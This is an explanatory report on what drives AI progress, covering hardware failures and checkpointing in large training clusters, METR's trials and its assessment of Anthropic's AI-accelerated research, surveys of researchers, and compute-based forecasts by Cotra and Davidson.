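*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the same estimate of 30 minutes for 100,000 chips. Network faults alone could cause failures this often. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that the first failure in a cluster of that size would come within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average.

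The failure rate depends on the equipment and how well its operators manage it. Jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta failed every 7.9 hours on average, according to *TrainMover* (2024). That is about six times the failure rate per chip in the Llama run. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) predicts that the latest hardware will fail more often than the Llama chips did because it has more memory and cables.

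A failed chip can take more capacity out of use in newer servers, which link 72 chips instead of eight, because some training methods can use only complete groups. If one chip in 1,000 is broken and the faults are spread evenly, a cluster loses about 0.8% of its capacity with groups of eight and about 7% with groups of 72.

Some faults are hard to notice. A chip or link may keep working but slow down, which holds up thousands of others. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A chip can also produce wrong results without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions in the Llama run to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

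### Checkpoints, spare machines and fault-tolerant training

Developers protect a run by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training. After a failure they go back to the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss but take time to save. In 1974 John Young published a rule for the best interval:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

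Suppose each save stops training for one minute. With failures every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work take up about 10% of the time. With failures every 30 minutes, the best interval falls to about 8 minutes and the share of time lost rises to 26%. If engineers cut the pause to six seconds by copying the data to storage while training continues, the loss falls to about 8%, even with failures this frequent. These figures exclude restart time.

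Spare machines let training restart faster after a hardware failure. The team behind K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, trained it on 60 machines with eight chips each and kept four more in reserve (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). When hardware problems occurred, which was almost every week, the team replaced the broken machine with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

In larger clusters, restarting can be slow. The software has to detect the fault, load hundreds of gigabytes of data for each chip and reconnect all the chips. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds. Detection can take another ten minutes if the software waits for a reply that doesn't arrive. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, now checks its machines continuously and detects many faults within 2 to 60 seconds, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure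 at ByteDance* (2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 9,600 chips doing useful work 97% of the time over three months, while Meta achieved more than 90% in the Llama run.

At 100,000 chips, restarting everything after each fault would waste most of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes an alternative in which groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops for repair, and the others carry on after a short pause. The paper assumes a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute repair and 12 copies of the model. With the new method, all the chips stop for three minutes, and 11 of the 12 copies work during the other seven:

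useful time if all chips stop = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

useful time if one copy stops = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 80% figure is a calculation, but the researchers tested recovery on about 98,000 chips. Bringing a repaired copy back into the run delayed training by about 100 seconds.

Developers still have little basis for choosing between such methods. *FailBench* (October 2026) introduced the first test to compare eight of them on the same hardware with the same faults.

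### Slower, but not stopped

The computing capacity lost to these failures is modest compared with the growth of training compute. A cluster that does useful work 80% of the time needs 1.25 times as much capacity to finish a run on schedule as one that works all the time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by that factor in about seven weeks. A cluster that does useful work only 44% of the time would need about 2.3 times as much capacity, which is equal to about six months of growth.

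Construction problems have caused longer delays: seven to nine months at Fairwater and perhaps two years at Project Jupiter. These delays have slowed the growth of computing power but not stopped it, since other sites opened in the meantime and Colossus 2 still set a new record. Hardware failures didn't stop the Llama run either. But companies have less reason to publish runs they abandoned, and none has described a single training run on a million chips.

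## Trials and company data on AI doing AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at several leading AI companies. In economic models, such systems add to the research workforce, but it is hard to measure how much they add. Researchers have tried to estimate this with trials that randomly assign who may use AI and with data from inside the companies.

### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

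In early 2025 METR recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers, who were paid $150 an hour, listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI on each task and compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts had forecast a cut of 38 to 39%, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown, a website for mathematics videos. After finishing the tasks, the developers still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

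The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code so well that an assistant could help them only a little. It doesn't show how AI affects researchers now. But it did show that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains in surveys.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

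METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can write and test code on their own. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
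| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so alone they do not show whether AI helped at all. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

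A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, so the measured saving is only about 7%.

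METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. It also became difficult to record time, because a developer can do something else while an agent works on a task.

METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI. The last design would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise for the same number of participants. Refusals and withheld tasks become a bigger problem as AI improves, since the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

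### Why more code is not the same as more progress

Companies have plenty of data on how much code their staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The figure had been 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Writing code is only part of research. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and one day to run. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the experiment takes 1.125 days instead of two, so it is finished 1.8 times as fast. If the programming took no time at all, the experiment would still take a day, and the gain could never exceed twofold. In general,

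total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

where c is the share of the original time that AI can speed up and s is how much faster it makes that share.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 8 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.3× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 4.7× | 9.2× | 10× |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but staff at Anthropic evidently don't. If coding had filled half of their time and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, code output could at most have doubled. Staff must be using code in place of other work, or writing code they would not have bothered with before.

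Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. If coding and other research work count equally, an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher would get 2.8 times as much done, even if AI helped with nothing except code. The answer barely changes under other assumptions about substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be about 23 times as fast to explain the data. Researchers would then spend only about 17% of their time on it and use the rest for other work, and their total output would still rise 2.7-fold.

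This calculation holds only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task when they could use AI. Dividing by a central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher to 2.1-fold. Some of the new code, such as extra tests or displays that nobody would have written by hand, may also be barely useful. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would reduce the gain per researcher to 1.6-fold. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5-fold, and others at METR disagree with the approach.

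Some of the merged code is also for products, which can bring in revenue without improving the next model. And AI is better at some parts of research than others. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. So even if researchers can test ideas much faster, they still have to come up with ideas worth testing.

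### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a large gain for each researcher becomes smaller on the way to a better model, because research also needs experimental compute. One formula, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes progress in methods proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If researchers work 2.8 times as fast and compute grows as before, progress in methods becomes 1.8 times as fast. For progress to become twice as fast, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

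Some AI progress comes from growth in training compute, so faster engineering has even less effect on the overall pace. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The essay treats engineering as one part of research labour, labour as one input to better methods, and better methods as perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress.

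Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from an assumed doubling in the pace of overall progress to calculate how much faster researchers must be. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, doubling the pace means 225-fold growth a year. If training compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency has to grow 45-fold instead of threefold, which is about 3.5 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency had already been growing tenfold a year, the result is 2.7 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

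If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making progress two to three times as fast requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times, the square of that increase. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that after several months at double speed, the required labour speed-up has risen to about ten times. Here, a tenfold speed-up means that each researcher works ten times as fast. This speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate.

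### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that overall progress has doubled comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

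Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses, such as those assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would mean that Anthropic had accelerated by less than a factor of 1.9.

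Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the newer internal models keep rising further above the old trend. After a one-time jump, they would have stayed a constant distance above it. The public models alone could fit such a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate.

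Most of the METR team shared its overall estimate that the pace of progress had doubled. That estimate also draws on evidence other than AECI and applies only to well-specified tasks. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. If both figures are right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

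AI seems to have done this mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's finding doesn't show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, because Anthropic was still adding staff and computing power.

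### Other explanations for the acceleration

A company's models could start improving faster because the compute used in its training runs had started growing faster. Steady growth in compute would not explain the change, because it already contributed to the earlier pace of improvement. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute and was confident that its growth had not sped up.

Anthropic's workforce was already nearly tripling each year, so hiring at that rate would likewise help explain why progress continued but not why it sped up. Still, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Progress could also have sped up because a company hired unusually good people or moved more of its staff into research. METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the dominant factor by October 2026.

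Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the first half of that judgment. In April the company said that the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from AI.

A new method can produce an acceleration of this size by itself. Epoch AI found that the shift to reasoning models in 2024 made progress two to three times as fast on three of its four measures, long before AI could do much research. Reinforcement learning and heavier use of inference compute probably explain the acceleration. The fourth measure, built from a set of machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

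Experimental compute is harder to rule out than training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute for them, since their ideas are worth little until tested. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experimental compute rise by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress on a logarithmic scale. Applying this to METR's 80% would give AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

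This may not contradict METR. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still the original cause. But Tadepalli's account, unlike METR's, implies that a shortage of chips for experiments would remove much of the acceleration even if AI systems kept getting better at research.

Cotra's tenfold estimate also depends on the answer. If extra research compute produced half of the acceleration, a much smaller speedup of researchers would be enough. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

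### What Anthropic kept out of the public report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR, the company removed most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. METR could still list the kinds of evidence removed, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

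These data would help most with the questions in the economic models. An internal estimate of algorithmic progress would show whether methods had improved as much as Cotra's calculation requires, and data on bottlenecks would show how often researchers wait for chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

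METR had some reasons to be tactful, since openly criticizing redactions could make other companies less willing to give it access. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

An earlier Anthropic report, published in February 2026, described the risk from automated research as low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The main evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered weak because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly criticizes a later survey for having no clear link to any particular definition of a speed-up.

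In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". It also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

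The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, the company wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

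### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

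A month later, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements can be true. In the Jones model, steady progress requires a growing research effort, so help from AI could be a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains without changing the trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Recent models may also have benefited from AI tools that were not yet in use for most of the period the October figures cover. A company's leaders also have reasons to talk up its progress, and an interview gives no numbers to check.

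The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be smaller than it looks. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers and its lowest alternative estimate of 1.1 are both close to no acceleration. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. The two companies use different internal indexes, and neither has published enough to put the indexes on one scale.

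The companies may also actually differ in how they use AI. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Google DeepMind gained much less than Anthropic because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents. It noted that many of Google's staff might be using Anthropic's models, which would narrow the gap. Google's newest models have since caught up considerably in coding. But if a person has to contribute to seven out of eight changes, the formula for a partly accelerated task implies that the human part of the work still limits the pace.

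The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding reportedly rose a hundredfold in six months. This measures how much the company uses AI for research, not how much that use helps. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would be trivial, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean that OpenAI was diverting half of its research compute to coding agents.

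At the upper end of that range, half of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 would be $2.5 billion a year, and its budget has grown several times over since then. A company would spend that much on agents only if it expected them to add more to research than the experiments they displaced. But the spending would show only that managers believe AI is useful, and METR's first trial found that users can be wrong about that.

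### A trial of labour against compute

Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments that could separate these explanations by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and computing power to research teams. In the simplest version, a company divides comparable teams into four groups. One group carries on as before, another gets twice the labour, a third gets twice the experimental compute, and the last gets double both. The extra labour can be a larger budget for AI agents, which is easier to change at short notice than the number of staff.

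The results would depend on how well labour and compute replace each other. With equal weights, the formula from the economic models predicts the following research effort, relative to the group that carries on as before:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Compute × 2 | Both × 2 | Labour × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.8 |
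| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Perfect substitution | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

Doubling the labour would detect a complete lack of substitution but would barely help distinguish the other cases, because their predictions differ by much less than research teams' results vary by chance. The predictions for elasticities of 0.5 and 1 are only 6% apart, although only the first implies a ceiling. A tenfold increase in labour would separate them clearly. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people for a trial, but they could give it ten times as many agents.

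Such a trial would also test Tadepalli's argument. If teams with more compute but the usual AI budget improved their methods almost as fast as teams with more of both, experimental compute would explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the teams with only more compute gained little, and teams with more agents gained a lot, METR's 80% would look more plausible.

The company would need a measure of research output that agents can't inflate as easily as lines of code, such as how much each team reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The teams should test their methods at several model sizes, since some improvements disappear in large training runs and others appear only at that scale. Discoveries also spread quickly inside a company, so a team with few agents could copy what a team with more agents had found, making the extra agents look less useful than they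 were.

A company could run the trial for a few months, but it would learn little about how fast ideas become harder to find. Teams with ten times the labour might make many easy discoveries at first and then slow down, and only a much longer trial would show whether that happens.

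## Surveys of which inputs researchers think matter

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences about what drives AI progress. The questions were nearly identical each time.

### Half as much of each input

Each question describes a past decade with less of one input and then asks, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" One version has 500 researchers instead of the actual 1,000. Others halve the effort put into training datasets, the funding of university and company labs, or the progress in algorithms. In the computing version, hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, about half as far on a logarithmic scale.

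In 2016, 352 researchers took part, or 21% of those contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 round had 738 responses, a rate of 17%. Each person saw only some of the questions, and in 2016 only 59 to 71 people answered each one about inputs. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) give these median answers:

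| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the much larger 2023 round, which had 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Respondents again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. Researcher effort again had the smallest estimated effect, this time along with algorithmic progress. The estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

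All three rounds took place before the first reasoning models and the first gigawatt data centres, so they record how researchers saw the field's history up to 2023.

### How to read the answers

The ranking depends partly on how large the imagined cuts were. By the end of the decade, a dollar would have bought a quarter as much computing, while the research workforce would have been half as large. A fourfold cut is two halvings. If each halving removes the same share of the remaining progress, the 50% loss from more expensive computing in the 2016 answers corresponds to 29% for a single halving, almost the same as the 30% for researchers. Computing still ranks ahead in the 2022 answers after this correction, at 37% to 25%. The correction is probably too large, because the price difference would have built up gradually over the decade.

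Respondents also had to decide for themselves what progress meant. Someone who believed that cheap computing was responsible for all progress should answer 46% if every doubling of computing per dollar counts as an equal step forward, but 75% if progress is proportional to computing per dollar. The 2016 survey gave the 75% calculation as an example, which may have raised some answers.

The five median losses add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022, so they can't be read as each input's share of the credit for progress. If each input had contributed separately, halving it would have removed half of its contribution, and the losses would have added up to about 50%. Respondents evidently thought the inputs depended on each other, and they do. Funding pays for both researchers and chips, and researchers produce the progress in algorithms. The question about computing covers only its price. In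 recent years higher spending has accounted for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, so much of what people now mean by the importance of compute would fall under funding.

The answers about researchers are easier to compare with the economic models. A loss of 25 to 30% from halving the workforce suggests strongly diminishing returns to extra people. Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, implies that halving the workforce would slow progress in methods by 32%. Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.8 implies 43%. The survey therefore fits the lower exponent better, although its respondents were judging all AI progress, not just methods.

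Nobody can check these answers, because the imagined decades never happened. Many respondents had not worked in their area of AI for the whole of the real decade either, since the median in 2023 was five years. Some probably also misunderstood the questions, because Grace and colleagues found more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. For example, an answer of 100% to the funding question literally means that half the funding would have produced no progress.

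Small changes in wording can also have large effects. The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked for the year by which this would have a 50% chance of happening put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put it 34 years away. If the questions about inputs are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, a ten-percentage-point difference between two inputs means little.

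The survey underrepresented the people who know most about frontier training. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. An academic may know well how much a new algorithm helped in published work, but has little chance to see how a leading company divides its chips between experiments and training runs.

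### What limits researchers' own projects

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked more than 400 AI researchers about their own work and got a different ranking. More of them named talent than computing power as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they could pursue. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power.

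The CSET results don't necessarily contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher who picks projects that the available computers can handle notices the shortage of good colleagues, but can still believe that the field as a whole advanced because computers became cheaper. The CSET survey is also several years old, and most AI researchers don't work on models that need tens of thousands of chips.

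In an even older survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants thought AI research would progress at least twice as fast if computing power were unlimited. The rest expected a smaller effect, so they must have thought that something else would soon hold researchers back. In the formula for combining labour and compute, unlimited compute exactly doubles research effort if the two have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Any finite gain implies an elasticity below 1, so unlimited AI labour would also produce only a finite gain with a fixed stock of chips. That is a lot to conclude from a quick answer to a hypothetical question, but it agrees with the economists who expect compute to be a bottleneck.

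### How much AI helps, according to its users

More recent surveys have asked about AI itself as an input to research. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person produces. Suppose a researcher needs a day to analyse some data by hand. With AI the analysis takes half a day, and the researcher spends the other half building an interactive display that would have taken four days by hand. The day's output would have taken five days without AI, so the speed gain is fivefold. But if the display is worth only a fifth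 as much as the analysis, the value of the day's work is 1.2 times what it would have been without AI.

The median speed gain was 3-fold. For value, METR used three questions:

- how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

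The medians for these ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR designed the first and last to give matching answers, so that someone who would have needed two months for one month's work should also report half the value. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find it hard to put a number on this.

Several findings suggest the gains are exaggerated. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. METR leans weakly towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier result and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that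 both had overstated the gain.

The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, a far smaller share than among its staff and their contacts. People who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to answer. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a substantial gain. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay.

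The trend may be more reliable than the level, because if respondents exaggerate by the same factor each year, that factor cancels out when years are compared. Asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. The best models gained roughly 14 ECI points between the first two dates, so the increase from 1.3 to 2 works out at about 3% per point. This is far below the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining acceleration would require. Their 9% estimate of the current gain is too high if the engineers' reports behind it describe speed more than value.

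Most of METR's respondents work outside the leading AI companies, and the gains may be larger inside them. METR recommends that those companies run similar surveys, define value carefully, and question managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers who decide whether to spend money on staff or AI tools have more practice comparing the two. METR plans to keep using questionnaires, despite their biases, as trials become harder to run.

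### The chance of a threefold acceleration

AI Impacts also asked researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

METR (2025) asked a narrower question in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, published that August. The 18 participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

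This is a tripling on a logarithmic scale, so if effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, it would have to grow 15³, or 3,375-fold, a year. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 675-fold a year.

The experts gave a threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements in post-training were the most likely to accelerate.

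METR then asked how the estimates would change if AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Success on a set of research tasks that take people about a day would have changed the estimates little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. One participant said that such short tasks don't test novelty or open-ended planning, and cited Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers as some evidence that these matter a lot for speeding up research. The two groups disagreed more about a case where a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

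METR asked eight experts, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the median considerably. It chose them for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently. The baseline ends before the first reasoning models, and the ECI has since risen by 14 points a year instead of 6. If its points track effective compute on a logarithmic scale, progress was already about 2.3 times the baseline rate when METR asked the question.

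## Forecasts that weigh the drivers, and how they fared

In the 2012 book chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed factors that could speed up or slow down progress toward human-level AI. The factors that could speed progress included more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, commercial incentives and the rewards for being first. Those that could slow it included an end to Moore's law, the depletion of easy discoveries, societal collapse and a reluctance to build such systems.

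Most of these still come up in arguments about the pace of AI. But the chapter gave no numbers for them, so a reader couldn't work out whether the end of Moore's law would delay progress by five years or fifty. To get a date, later forecasters had to estimate how fast each driver was growing and how much further it had to grow.

### Compute needed against compute affordable

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a model for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model compares the training compute needed to build such AI with the compute a developer could afford each year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

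Cotra could not directly measure the requirement, so the model uses estimates from biology. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. The evolution of nervous systems took roughly 10⁴¹. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to estimates between these two, which are based on training a neural network roughly the size of a brain.

Affordable compute grows for three reasons. From 2025, Cotra assumed, spending on the largest training run would double every two years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Taking two and a half years for the last of these,

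1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (hardware) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5 times a year

At that rate, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years. Cotra also capped spending at 1% of American GDP. Once a developer reached the cap, another factor of ten would take about four years. The biological estimates span 17 factors of ten, so the weights Cotra put on them affect the date more than any of the growth rates. The median date was about 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022.

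### Investment and automation feeding each other

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lets the growth rates respond to AI, whereas Cotra fixed them in advance. In the model, investors pay for chips, for research into better chips and for research into better software, all of which raise the effective compute of the largest training run. A larger run produces AI that can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including research. That AI adds to the workforce and attracts more investment in chips and research.

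In Davidson's central case, AI that can do every cognitive task would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and AI that can do 20% of the tasks would require 10,000 times less. Crossing that gap would take about ten years if effective compute grew at Cotra's rate of 2.5-fold a year, and about three and a half years if it grew 15-fold a year. Davidson thought the odds were roughly even that it would take less than three years.

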